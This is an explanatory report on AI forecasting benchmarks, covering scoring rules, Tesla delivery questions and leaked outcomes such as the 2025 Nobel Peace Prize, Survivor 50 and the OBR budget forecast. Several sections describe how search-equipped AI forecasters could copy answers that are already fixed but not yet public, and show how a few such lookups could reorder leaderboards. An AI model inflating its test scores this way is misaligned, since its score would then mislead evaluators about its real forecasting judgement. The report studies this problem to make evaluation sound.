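# AI forecasting tests and questions whose answers are already fixed but not yet public

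## When an outcome is fixed before it is public

A forecasting question asks how likely an outcome is before the forecaster can check it, such as whether inflation will exceed 3% next month, who will win an election, or how many cars a company will sell this quarter. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets collect people's probabilities and, once the outcome is known, score each forecaster by the probability they gave to what happened. Researchers now put the same questions to AI systems. The answers to most AI tests are somewhere on the internet, where a model may have read them during training, but the answer to a question about next month should not exist yet.

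AI systems have become good at this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems had by July 2026 reached an accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. (The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison rests on extrapolation.)

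For some questions, though, the outcome is already fixed when the question is asked. A jury has voted but not announced the winner, or a broadcaster has already filmed the final of a contest that it will show in the autumn. To nearly everyone, these are still questions about the future. But an AI system that searches the web may find the answer and copy it, and its score will look the same as one earned by judgement. Whether this can happen depends mostly on the order of a few dates.

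### The dates in a question's life

Every question on Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, has an open date, when forecasting begins, and a closing date, after which nobody can enter or change a forecast. It also has a resolution date, when the platform expects to rule on the outcome.

Other moments depend on events outside the platform. The settling time is when the outcome can no longer change. Someone first learns the outcome then or later. The publication time is when somebody officially makes it public, and the organiser's ruling, called resolution, normally follows.

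In a football match, the result becomes public within seconds of being fixed. The final whistle settles it, and the whole stadium learns it at once. An organiser who closes the question at kick-off can be sure that nobody looked the answer up. Lookup here means getting the answer from a source that states or directly reveals it, rather than inferring it from evidence.

For other questions, the outcome is settled before it is published, so it matters when a forecaster answers. Before the settling time, a forecaster can only weigh evidence, because there is no answer to look up. Between settling and publication, the answer exists, but an outsider can get it only through leakage, meaning any route by which, before it forecasts, a forecaster gets information it was not meant to have. After publication, anyone can search for the answer, and only closing the question keeps forecasters from using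 it. The closing time, the latest moment at which anyone can answer, is therefore the organiser's main means of control.

Metaculus requires a question to close at least one hour before its resolution date. Because this deadline doesn't depend on when the outcome is fixed or published, a question can meet it and still accept forecasts after somebody knows the answer. Under certain conditions, moderators can later change the closing time to an earlier one, which is called retroactive closing.

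The recorded dates are also a poor guide to when an outcome became fixed. Metaculus says the listed resolution date is often only approximate. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a collection of expert, crowd and AI forecasts, warns that its status labels follow the date Metaculus recorded each resolution, not the date of the earlier real-world event or the retroactive closing date. A researcher who treats the recorded date as the date of the event will count some looked-up answers as forecasts.

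### A carmaker's quarter

Questions about Tesla's quarterly deliveries are common in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus gave them as a typical example of the questions in its spring 2026 contest for AI forecasters. The outcome becomes fixed gradually, as deliveries add up over the quarter.

Tesla's delivery count for the third quarter of 2026 started at zero on July 1 and rose by one with each car handed to a customer. By mid-September most of the total was already fixed, although no outsider could have said exactly what it was. The last handover on September 30 settled it. A firm that books each sale has a running count, so staff with access to the sales records could presumably have put the total within a narrow range that night. The public learned the figure on October 2, when Tesla (2026) announced 486,532 deliveries.

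Outsiders had not worked out the total. *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2026 deliveries slip 2% to 486,532, but beat estimates* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the 24 analysts in Tesla's own survey had predicted an average of 461,974 deliveries, about 5% too low. Fox Business' *Tesla posts stronger-than-expected quarterly deliveries* (2026) reported that the shares rose nearly 2% before the market opened that morning. If the total had been common knowledge on October 1, the announcement would have given investors little reason to pay more. A few people could still have known, since a handful of well-informed buyers might not move the price of so large a company enough to reflect what they knew.

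A question about a whole year settles in larger and more visible steps. Good Judgment Open's *How many total vehicles will Tesla deliver in 2026?* (2026) offers seven bands, from fewer than 1.6 million to 2 million or more. By October 2, Tesla had published deliveries for the first three quarters, which totaled 1,324,681 cars. The weakest of those quarters was the first, with 358,023 deliveries (Tesla, 2026), and the strongest was the third. A fourth quarter anywhere between those two would put the year's total between about 1.68 and 1.81 million, a range that overlaps only two of the seven bands. A forecaster can properly look up the first three quarters in Tesla's press releases and then needs to forecast only the fourth.

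While a quarter is still running, the part of the result that is already settled is not public, but it can be estimated from other data. FutureSearch's *Tesla deliveries in Q2* (2026), an AI-generated forecast made shortly before the end of June, used European car registrations, Chinese wholesale figures, weekly insurance data from China and the stock of roughly 50,000 unsold cars left from the first quarter. This is close to nowcasting, which means estimating a present or recent quantity that nobody has yet measured or reported. The forecast was centred in the high 430,000s, well above most bank analysts, and gave an 11% chance to a total above 480,000. Tesla (2026) reported 480,126 on July 2, just inside that range. Someone who saw Tesla's own tally a week after the forecast could have given the answer with near certainty, without any of this analysis.

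Organisers have mostly closed these questions when the total becomes fixed. The Metaculus user RyanBeck (2025), in *What will the total number of Tesla vehicle deliveries be for Q1*, set a question that opened on March 3, 2025, closed on March 31, the last day of the quarter, and resolved on April 2. The combined forecast from 72 forecasters was 357,000 deliveries, but the actual total was below 350,000. The betting exchange Kalshi, under the terms in *TESLA*, ends trading on the last day of the quarter and settles the contract after the company releases its figure. Good Judgment Open's question for the year closes at one minute past midnight, California time, on January 1, 2027. These closing dates prevent forecasters from looking up the finished total, though a forecast entered on the last afternoon still concerns a quarter that is almost over.

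The wording of a question can change when its outcome is fixed. The number of cars Tesla *delivers* in a quarter is fixed on the quarter's last day, but the number it *reports* is not strictly fixed until the release, because the company could in principle still correct its count. Later revisions can also matter. Kalshi ignores any that come after a contract expires, while ForecastBench scores questions drawn from statistical series against the latest available data, so a revised figure can change an answer that looked final.

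### Who holds the answer, and for how long

The Tesla total is an easy case, because it becomes public about two days after it is fixed and only one firm holds it until then. Other outcomes stay hidden for months, or are handled by hundreds of people before publication. The table lists the main kinds and roughly how long each stays hidden.

| Kind of case | Example | Who holds the answer | For how long |
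|---|---|---|---|
| Embargoed statistics and study results | A monthly inflation rate; the outcome of a drug trial | The statistics office and sometimes a few officials; the researchers, their sponsor, the journal, and reporters under embargo | Hours to days for most statistics, weeks or months for studies |
| Recorded events | A television final filmed ahead of broadcast | Contestants, crew, the broadcaster, perhaps a studio audience | Weeks to months |
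| Sealed decisions | A prize committee's vote; a court's ruling before its release | The members and their staff | Hours to months |
| Quantities already fixed but not yet compiled | A carmaker's deliveries on the night the quarter ends; a country's output in the quarter just over | Nobody as a whole, though many people hold parts | Until someone adds up the parts, from hours to months |
| Past questions with the answer walled off | An election of 2024, put to a system limited to information from 2023 | Everyone except the forecaster | As long as the test runs |
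| Answers sealed by a test's designer | An experimental result held back for use as a test question | The designer and whoever produced the result | As long as the designer chooses |

A question can move from one row to another. Tesla's total is an uncompiled quantity at midnight on the last day and becomes an unreleased statistic as soon as somebody inside the firm adds it up. Until then, nobody can leak the total, so an outsider has to reconstruct it from registrations and similar traces. Once it is compiled, anyone who knows it can leak it in a single message.

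Market rules against insider trading reflect an expectation that some people will know an outcome before it is public. For example, Robinhood's page *Tesla deliveries in Q1 2026* bars employees of the source agency, which here is Tesla, and anyone with material non-public information about the figure from trading the contract. The ban is not evidence that anyone at Tesla has ever placed such a bet.

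### What an AI forecaster with search does

A language model learns from a large body of text, none of which should date from after the model's training cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that developers publish this date to warn users that answers may be out of date, not to certify for forecasting tests that the model knows nothing later. Later rounds of training can add newer facts. The release date is a more reliable limit on what a model knows, because most developers do not change a model's weights after releasing it.

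A model on its own therefore has little or no information about this month's news, so a forecasting agent searches before it answers. Metaculus's standard bots do this in the simplest way. A news service called AskNews supplies a summary of recent articles, and the program adds it to a fixed prompt with the question, some background, the exact resolution criteria and today's date. The model writes down how much time remains until the outcome is known, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes, and finally a probability.

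Stronger systems search more. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July 2026, breaks a question into sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves material and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 contest among 173 bots, ran several research services in parallel. It also took screenshots of the links given for resolving the question and had a model process them.

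That last step is sensible, because the page that will settle a question often carries the latest data on it, but the answer is also likely to appear there first. These designs don't separate searching for evidence from searching for the answer. Both use the same queries, and a filter that favours recent pages also favours pages that give the outcome. The standard Metaculus prompt includes the sentence "These criteria have not yet been satisfied". That may be false for a question that has settled out of public view, and the model can check this only by finding the answer.

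### Live tests and pastcasting

There are two ways to test an AI forecasting system. One is a live test, in which the organiser puts open questions to the system, records its forecasts, and scores them as the outcomes come in. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) does this by running a fixed prompt on most of the platform's open questions. Paleka and colleagues call live testing the gold standard, but the scores can take months or years to arrive, by which time newer models have replaced the ones tested.

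Pastcasting, also called backtesting, is quicker than a live test because the score is available the same day. The tester uses questions that have already been resolved and limits the system's information to an earlier date. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, give the example of whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023, which is a fair question for a model whose training stopped before the end of that year. The tester has to keep the answers, which are already public, out of the system's training data and search results. In a live test, the answers are mostly safe until publication, and the risk is that someone learns them early.

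### Unknown to the public, or unknown to anyone

Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench as a live test largely to avoid the problems of pastcasting. They promised questions about future events with "no known answer at the time of submission", and argued that resolutions cannot leak into training data because each is "only determined in the future". Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, also sees no risk of training contamination because the outcomes are not yet known.

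This is close to right as a claim about training, since a model cannot have learned in the spring a number that nobody wrote down until October. But the two phrases from Karger and colleagues mean different things. Nobody knows an outcome that will be determined in the future, while an outcome with no known answer may be unknown only to the people who wrote the question. On October 1, 2026, Tesla's third-quarter deliveries were already fixed, but the public did not know the number.

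The original ForecastBench design asked about dates from one week to ten years ahead. At the long horizons, the outcome is not yet fixed when the forecast is made. At short horizons, it can already be fixed if the question is about slowly published data. For example, if a statistics office issues a series monthly, the value that appears a week from now may describe a month that has already ended.

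Access to search matters as much as training data. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, call the benchmark "contamination-free" and describe two leaderboards, one for models without extra tools and one for tournament entries, which may use tools and added context. Even with clean training data, a tournament entry that uses web search can look for a figure that leaked the night before, which a model without tools cannot do.

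## What a score measures when the answer can be found

Someone who used car registrations to estimate Tesla's third-quarter deliveries on the evening of October 1, 2026, was working out a fact about the past, because the quarter had ended the day before. An organiser who scores AI systems on such questions has to decide whether this still counts as forecasting, because the score is supposed to measure a particular ability.

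### Chance and ignorance

Suppose somebody rolls a die under a cup. Before the roll, the probability of a six is one in six. After the roll, the number is fixed, but anyone who can't see it should still give a six one chance in six. Psychologists call the uncertainty before the roll aleatory, because it comes from chance, and the uncertainty after it epistemic, because it comes from ignorance.

Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. President Obama called the question of whether bin Laden was there "a 55/45 situation". He was either there or not, and better intelligence could have settled which. The raid's success also depended on chance, such as how the equipment performed that night, which no intelligence gathered beforehand could have removed. Many forecasting questions involve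 both kinds of uncertainty. In mid-September, someone forecasting Tesla's deliveries for the quarter didn't know how many cars had already been delivered, and deliveries over the remaining two weeks still depended partly on chance.

People treat questions about the future differently from questions whose answers are fixed but unknown to them, even when the odds are the same. *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) describes a 1970 experiment in which Rothbart and Snyder had people bet on a die, either before the roll or after it but before anyone saw the result. Those who bet before the roll were more confident and staked more money. Rothbart and Snyder attributed this to magical thinking, a feeling that one can still influence a die that has not landed. Heath and Tversky therefore tested a case where influence is implausible. They offered 184 people a choice between guessing whether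 a randomly chosen stock would rise or fall tomorrow and guessing whether it had risen or fallen yesterday, without checking the newspaper. A correct guess would win $5 either way, and 67% preferred to bet on tomorrow. Brun and Teigen (1990) found the same preference for guessing beforehand with a die, the sex of a child and a football match.

Heath and Tversky's explanation is that people like to bet where they feel competent, and judge their competence by comparing what they know with what anyone could know. A person who has to guess yesterday's price feels ignorant because it is in the newspaper, whereas nobody knows tomorrow's price.

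The preference was less stable than these studies suggested. Robinson, Pendle and colleagues (2009), in *Guessing imagined and live chance events*, found it again when adults imagined throwing a die. With a real die, children, 15-year-olds and 17 adults preferred to guess after the throw. Harris, Rowley and colleagues, in *Agency affects adults', but not children's, guessing preferences*, note that the result with a real die contradicts the competence hypothesis. Together, the studies show that people feel a difference between guessing the past and guessing the future, but they don't clearly show which people prefer or why.

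People also express more certainty about settled facts than about future events. Fox and Ulkumen report a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates in which participants claimed complete certainty more than 15 times as often on general-knowledge questions as on upcoming basketball games. The participants were more overconfident on the general-knowledge questions too.

Someone guessing a die roll alone, with no way to look under the cup, should give the same probability before and after the roll. In a contest, the timing matters a lot, because once the die has landed, a rival may have peeked. For the same reason, it makes sense to be reluctant to bet on yesterday's stock price against opponents who might have read the newspaper.

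The distinction between chance and ignorance is not always clear. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post on machine learning, describes a system that has narrowed its explanations to two, one giving an event probability 0 and the other probability 1. According to the post, this is the greatest possible epistemic uncertainty under some definitions in use and the least under others, and the definitions are equally well grounded. A forecaster is in the same position when a question has been settled but the answer is not public. An organiser would therefore do better to distinguish inferring an answer from looking it up than to sort questions into "chance" and "ignorance" and call only the first kind forecasting. Estimating Tesla's total on October 1 from registrations and unsold stock takes the same skills as estimating it on September 15, while copying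 it from a leaked spreadsheet takes different skills.

### "Predicted" or "leaked"

A market on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, shows how hard that distinction can be to make. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the center wanted no publicity before the release. On May 20 a Manifold user opened a market on whether another well-recognised letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month.

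Traders who had no evidence of any such statement quickly pushed the probability down from 50% to 10%. The market's creator and several others then bought Yes. One of them had seen the text, the list of signatories and the release date, and had told two more people by May 23. When other users grew suspicious, the insiders filled the comments with jokes, which persuaded some people that the market was a prank. According to one participant, a few of them agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying at a low price. The center asked the creator to delete the market, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential information. Google had also indexed the statement by mistake, so a determined searcher could have found it. The center published the statement on May 30.

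Forum users later argued about whether the market had "predicted" the statement. One called the word misleading and said "leaked" or "knew about" would be more accurate, because predicting something normally means judging it likely from other information. Another replied that predicting just means saying something will happen before it does, for whatever reason. On this view, even acting on something that seems certain takes skill, because such things sometimes don't happen.

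The second user's case is stronger than it first seems. The question was whether the statement would *appear* by May 31, and the center could still have postponed it while the insiders were buying, so the outcome was not yet settled. The insiders had read a plan and had to judge whether the center would keep to it. But that took little judgement, and they had the plan only because someone had shared it in breach of confidence. That is leakage as this report uses the term, and it happened before the settling time.

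The site's best trader at the time had no inside information and did much harder work. The trader was 95% sure that somebody was trading on inside knowledge, which was correct, and inferred from the pattern of purchases in this market and two companion markets for June and July that the date was still uncertain. On May 29 the trader put the probability of publication in May at 55%, bet on No at the prevailing price, and lost. Under a scoring rule of the kind Metaculus uses, an insider who said 99% would have scored about 59 points more than this trader, who had less information.

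### Research and judgement

There is a reasonable case for giving forecasters credit for everything they find. People who ask for a forecast want to know what will happen, so if the answer is in an obscure filing, a forecaster serves them best by finding it. In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Metaculus's analysis of its spring contest for AI forecasters, Wilson (2026) advises bot makers to add good web scraping and to work more on research than on reasoning. Several bot makers also named the quality of research as a bottleneck. A rule against finding decisive evidence would penalize bots for good research, which is what they need to improve. The rule would also be hard to write, because there is no clear line between strong evidence and decisive evidence.

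Others think such scores don't measure what forecasts are used for. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies to the claim that AI systems lead on ForecastBench's "market questions". Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the matter. It points out that some of these questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from sports databases and climate records. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data are sparse. The company also complains that nobody has checked whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly aggregate market prices.

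The two sides want different things from a score. Lookups should count if the goal is to measure how useful a system's answers were last quarter, since those answers really were useful, but not if the goal is to predict how it will do on questions that nobody can answer yet. Most readers of a leaderboard use it for the second purpose. A system that looks up one answer in twenty during a test will not be able to do so when a government asks whether a ceasefire will hold until spring.

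Research is still a skill on those harder questions, so a score that excluded all research would be misleading too. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues treat research and judgement as separate strengths and report that their test, BTF-2, can distinguish them. It has 1,417 resolved questions and a fixed collection of 15 million documents. Distinguishing the two strengths is the right aim, but an ordinary score combines them in a single number.

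### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasting 50% on every question gives a score of 0.25.

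Metaculus builds its scores on logarithms instead. Its head-to-head score compares two forecasters on one question:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(a / b)

Here *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the first and second forecasters gave to what happened. If both gave it the same probability, the score is zero. If the first gave 80% and the second 40%, the first is ahead by 100 × ln 2, or about 69 points. For contests with many entrants, Metaculus also uses a Peer score, which is a forecaster's average lead over all the others, measured the same way.

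Both rules are *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the probability it believes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to illustrate a rule that isn't proper, in which the score is simply the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. Someone who honestly gave a six a one-in-six chance would average 0.72, while someone who said 5% would average 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The logarithmic rule removes that incentive by penalizing confident mistakes heavily.

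### What finding the answer does to the score

The Brier score splits into two parts, and the split shows what a lookup changes. Let Y be the outcome (1 or 0), let I stand for all the information the forecaster has, and let p be its forecast, which can depend only on I. Then

E[(p − Y)²] = E[Var(Y | I)] + E[(p − P(Y=1 | I))²]

where E means the average over many questions. P(Y=1 | I) is the probability that the information justifies, and for short it can be called q. To derive the formula, write p − Y as (p − q) + (q − Y) and square it. This gives the two squares and a cross term, 2(p − q)(q − Y). Once the information is given, p and q are fixed numbers and Y averages out to q, so the cross term averages to zero.

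The first part, Var(Y | I), equals q(1 − q) and is the uncertainty that remains when a forecaster has weighed its information perfectly. The second part is the penalty for weighing that information badly, and it comes closest to measuring judgement.

On a set of questions where the public evidence justifies 70%, the first part is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A careful forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average. A rash one says 90%, which adds 0.2² = 0.04, and scores 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time. If the rash forecaster then finds the answers and gives 99% to whatever happened, the first part falls to zero, because nothing is uncertain once Y is part of the information. The second part falls to 0.01² = 0.0001, because there is no longer any evidence to weigh. The rash forecaster now scores far better than the careful one without having become any better at judging evidence.

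Legitimate research also reduces the first part. Suppose it moves the justified probability to 90% on three quarters of these questions and to 10% on the rest. The average is still 70%, but the first part falls from 0.21 to 0.09, because the remaining uncertainty on every question is now 0.9 × 0.1. A lookup would reduce it to zero, and the formula has no threshold that separates research from a lookup.

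The first part also does not depend on whether the uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance. The question of whether a die shows a six adds 1/6 × 5/6, or about 0.14, to the score of someone who cannot see it, whether the die is still in the air or already under a cup. This part, often called irreducible, is irreducible only for a forecaster who learns nothing more.

The result also holds for any other strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one where only the honest forecast has the best expected score. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, proved that under such a rule, a forecaster who uses its information correctly does at least as well on average when it has more. It does strictly better unless the extra information leaves its forecasts unchanged. The answer itself is the most informative thing a forecaster could have. *Eliciting Expertise without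 Verification* (2018) has a similar lemma that, among agents who start from the same beliefs, the better-informed agent has the higher expected score.

### How few lookups it takes

How much a lookup improves a forecaster's score depends on the forecast they would have given without it. The table shows the improvement from moving to 99% on an outcome that turns out to be true.

| Probability given to the true outcome before the lookup | Head-to-head points gained | Brier score saved on that question |
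|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 21.3 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 68.3 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 159.9 | 0.64 |

Looking up an obvious answer adds almost nothing to a score, and the large gains come from toss-ups and surprises. Those gains can exceed the margins that now decide contests. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, a team of ten professional forecasters faced a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. According to Wilson, the bots finished 1.25 head-to-head points per question behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. A team that moves from 50% to 99% on one true outcome gains 68.3 points, or 0.69 points per question averaged over all 99. Finding two such answers would add 1.38 points per question, which is more than the 1.25-point gap.

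By the summer the gap had narrowed further, to 0.26 points, again in the professionals' favour and far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). In a comparison of 99 questions, finding the answer to just one would change the gap by more than twice that amount.

These calculations show how sensitive the result is, but they aren't evidence that the bots looked anything up. The professionals can search the web too, and if both teams find the same answer, the head-to-head score for that question is about zero. Lookups are also a poor explanation for the bots' progress over the past year. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team trailed by 20.03 points, and by the following spring it had gained almost 19. To gain that much from lookups on toss-up questions, the team would have needed to find about 27 answers in 99 questions. Most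 of the improvement surely has another source, but a couple of leaked answers could easily decide the order of two teams that finish a point apart.

The way the bot team combines its forecasts gives some protection against found answers. On yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, which for ten members is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth highest. Suppose all ten would have said 50%, but some find the answer and say 99%. If four find it, the median stays at 50% and the team gains nothing. If five do, the median rises to 74.5% and the team gains about 40 points. If six do, the median reaches 99% and the team gains the full 68.3 points. So about half the team has to find the answer, which is more likely than it sounds because bots that use the same news service or search engine may well find the same page.

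Numeric questions, 27 of the 99 in spring, have less protection against a single well-informed member, because the team averages its members' probability distributions. If one member puts ten times as much probability on the true value as each of the other nine, the team's probability there is 1.9 times what it would have been if that member had matched the others.

When a bot competes on its own, any answer it finds counts fully toward its score because its forecast isn't combined with others in a median. Metaculus ranked the spring bots by the sum of their Peer scores over all questions. The winner, GreeneiBot2, had 5,442 points and the runner-up had 5,293. If the runner-up alone had found the answers to three toss-up questions, it would have gained 205 points and finished first.

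The effect on the Brier score is similar. Suppose a system averages 0.12 and finds the answers to 5% of the questions, which are about as hard as the rest. Its score on those falls to practically zero, so its average improves by 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006, to 0.114. If the answers it finds are to toss-ups, on which it would have scored 0.25, the improvement is about 0.0125. On BTF-3, a leading pastcasting test, FutureSearch's *Evals* lists scores of 0.116 and 0.120 for the top two systems in summer 2026, a gap of only 0.004. That test runs on stored web pages, so the answers "cannot be looked up" (Epoch AI, *BTF-3*), and the gap is given here only for scale. FutureSearch calls a lasting difference of 0.01 between forecasting systems a substantial gap, and a system could close one that size by looking up about one answer in twelve.

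### When the answer it finds is wrong

An apparent answer can be wrong. A leaked shortlist may be fake, or a search tool may return last year's figure under this year's heading. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 99% because of such a source, and is wrong, has assigned only 1% to the actual outcome. The score changes by 100 × ln(0.01 / 0.5), a loss of 391 points, which is more than the forecaster would gain from making the same move on five correct answers. Averaged over 99 questions, the loss is almost 4 points, about three times the gap between the two teams in spring.

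Moving a forecast from 50% to 99% gains 68.3 points if the source is right and loses 391 if it is wrong, so the move raises the expected score only if the source is more than 85% likely to be right. Metaculus accepts forecasts up to 99.9%, but going that high adds less than one point to the gain and 230 to the loss, which raises the break-even point to 90%. Under the Brier score, moving from 50% to 99% improves the score by 0.25 if the source is right and worsens it by 0.73 if it is wrong, so the break-even point is lower, at about 75%.

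This gives some support to the view that using found answers is a skill. An agent that checks where a number came from will do better than one that believes every page with a confident headline. But a forecaster can also trust a source partially. If a source is right 85% of the time, moving to 99% gains nothing on average, while moving to 85% gains 27 points. The penalty for false finds therefore encourages forecasters to discount doubtful sources, but it does not discourage them from searching for good ones. A genuine press release that somebody has posted a day early needs almost no discount.

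Changing the formula will not solve the problem. An organiser could cap forecasts at 95%, but finding the answer to a toss-up question would still be worth 64 points instead of 68, and every honest forecaster with good reason to say 99% would have to understate its belief. A rule that penalised confident correct answers more heavily would no longer be proper, and forecasters would learn to misreport their probabilities on all questions, including those that nobody could have looked up. Any proper rule rewards extra information as well as honesty, as Holzmann and Eulert proved. The reward is the same however the forecaster got the information, because the rule uses only the probability and the outcome.

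## How embargoed results, recorded shows and sealed decisions get out early

The harm a hidden answer does depends on how it leaks and how long before publication. In several recent cases, the first or most visible sign of the answer was a price on a prediction market. People there trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 73 cents means traders as a group consider the event about 73% likely.

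### A prize committee's vote

The five-member Norwegian Nobel Committee chose the winner of the 2025 Peace Prize on Monday, October 6, according to local media reports cited in Bloomberg's *Unusual Polymarket Bets on Peace Prize Winner Spur Probe* (2025). The Nobel Peace Center's *Announcement of the Nobel Peace Prize 2025* (2025) gave the announcement time as 11:00 on Friday, October 10. For those four days, only the members and the people who worked with them should have known that the winner was María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader.

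Shortly after midnight on Friday, bets on Machado to win the Nobel Peace Prize surged on Polymarket, a Panama-based exchange outside US regulation. The Daily Observer's *Nobel Institute confirms leak of peace prize winner* (2026) reports that her odds rose from 3.75% to nearly 73% in under two hours. No news explained the rise, and no expert or media outlet had named her among the favourites, according to RNZ's *Possible Nobel leak was 'likely' espionage* (2025). A forecaster who copied the price after the jump instead of before it would have gained about 297 head-to-head points, more than four times the gain from looking up the answer to a 50-50 question.

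Some of the buyers may have had no inside information. MercoPress' *Betting spike ahead of Machado's Nobel Peace Prize* (2026) reports that one account staked nearly $70,000 in the last hours and made about $30,000. Those figures imply an average price of about 70 cents a share, so the account either bought mostly after the price jump or caused much of it. Anyone who noticed the jump and suspected a leak could have bought at the same price.

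Nobody has established how the name got out. The Nobel Institute's director called espionage "highly likely" the day after the announcement, and told Reuters in January 2026 that "the digital domain still is the main suspect" (*Nobel Committee says Peace Prize winner likely revealed early by digital spying*, 2026). According to the Institute's statement, quoted in Orain's *The Nobel Institute confirms that the Machado prize was leaked* (2026), experts examined its physical and digital systems but did not find out how anyone obtained the information, who did so, or whether a state was involved. They did find weaknesses, and the Institute admitted that it had planned many of its new security measures before the leak but had not put them in place.

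The Institute considers a cyberattack the most likely explanation, but the public evidence for any leak is mainly the betting. The odds would have moved the same way if somebody who knew the name had told a friend.

### A television final

On the American reality show *Survivor*, contestants vote each other out and a jury of eliminated players chooses the winner. CBS finished filming the 50th season in June 2025 and broadcast it from February 25 to May 20, 2026. In the previous nine seasons, the host read out the jury's votes in Fiji as soon as the jurors cast them. This time the host waited until a live finale in Los Angeles, so fewer people than usual may have known the winner, according to Axios' *"Survivor 50" hasn't aired yet, but Kalshi, Polymarket have picked a winner*. But each juror knew their own vote, and the jurors could have worked out the result by telling each other how they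 had voted.

In about October 2025, a user of the Reddit forum SpoiledSurvivor who had been right about the last few seasons wrote that Aubry Bracco had won an unaired season of *Survivor*. Kalshi opened its market on the season later, six weeks before the premiere, and early trades gave Bracco a 61% chance, according to Moneywise's *'It doesn't sit well with me as a human'* (2026). The price reached 83% by January 28 and 98% before the finale, which Bracco won.

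A few days after the premiere, someone bet $45,500 on Bracco and eventually made a $4,500 profit. The bettor paid about 91 cents a share, which makes sense only if they thought the bet had a better than 91% chance of winning. Traders who are confident in an answer have a reason to keep buying until the price matches their confidence, which is how their information gets into the price.

Kalshi investigated, and its head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, said no traders with large positions seemed to have a connection to the show or the network. He said thousands of people had taken early positions that matched the outcome, probably because of public rumours. Raskin (2026), in *I Watched 49 Seasons of Survivor Unspoiled*, objects that nobody knows how the Reddit user got the name, or whether that person made money from it.

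The dates support DeNault, since the post came before the market. The price does too, because it had slipped to nearly 75% just before the premiere, and a crowd of people who had seen the votes would presumably have pushed it higher. Insiders could still have placed small bets or held back to keep the price low, as some traders did in the Manifold market on the AI risk statement. Kalshi's account also concerns only who traded. If the Reddit post came from somebody on the production, the secret leaked even if every later trader had only read it online.

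The market also spread the answer to people who had avoided spoilers. Raskin had watched 49 seasons without visiting spoiler forums, and learned the likely winner when an acquaintance asked about Bracco being such a big favourite. According to the same article, the odds rose each week to around 98% for the contestant who would be eliminated in that Wednesday's episode.

### Unreleased videos

In another case, Kalshi did find an insider, an editor for a YouTube channel who knew what was in its videos before the channel posted them and traded on contracts about their contents. The outcome of such a contract is fixed once the video is finished, and becomes public when the video goes online. According to the law firm Katten (2026), Kalshi noticed the editor's "near-perfect trading success on markets with low odds". It suspended the editor for two years and fined them $20,397.58, made up of $5,397.58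 in profits and a $15,000 penalty.

Unlike Machado's price, these prices were low when the insider bought, so other traders had not picked up the answer. Anyone who checked such a market earlier would have learned nothing about the video. The price in a market on a settled question can therefore reflect all, part or none of the answer, depending on who has traded so far.

The Nobel and *Survivor* cases also became famous because the favourite won. A sudden rise in the price of a losing candidate gets much less attention, so these cases show that leaks can affect prices, but not how often a candidate whose price suddenly rises goes on to win.

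### A budget forecast at a guessable address

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official economic forecasts that accompany the government's Budget. It publishes them when the Chancellor finishes the Budget speech, because they reveal the tax and spending decisions in the speech. In November 2025 the forecast came out about two hours early. The OBR's own inquiry and a second investigation reconstructed what happened nearly minute by minute. The second, *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), was by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

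| Time on November 26, 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:02 | The OBR emails the finished document to its web developer |
| 11:30 to 11:35 | The developer uploads it to a part of the website that everyone involved believes is private |
| 11:35 | Somebody downloads it for the first time |
| 11:41 | Reuters reports that the Budget will raise taxes by £26.1 billion by 2029–30 |
| 12:07 | The developer renames the file, and a copy appears on the Internet Archive |
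| 12:34 | The Chancellor begins the speech |
| 13:38 | The speech ends and the OBR officially publishes the forecast |

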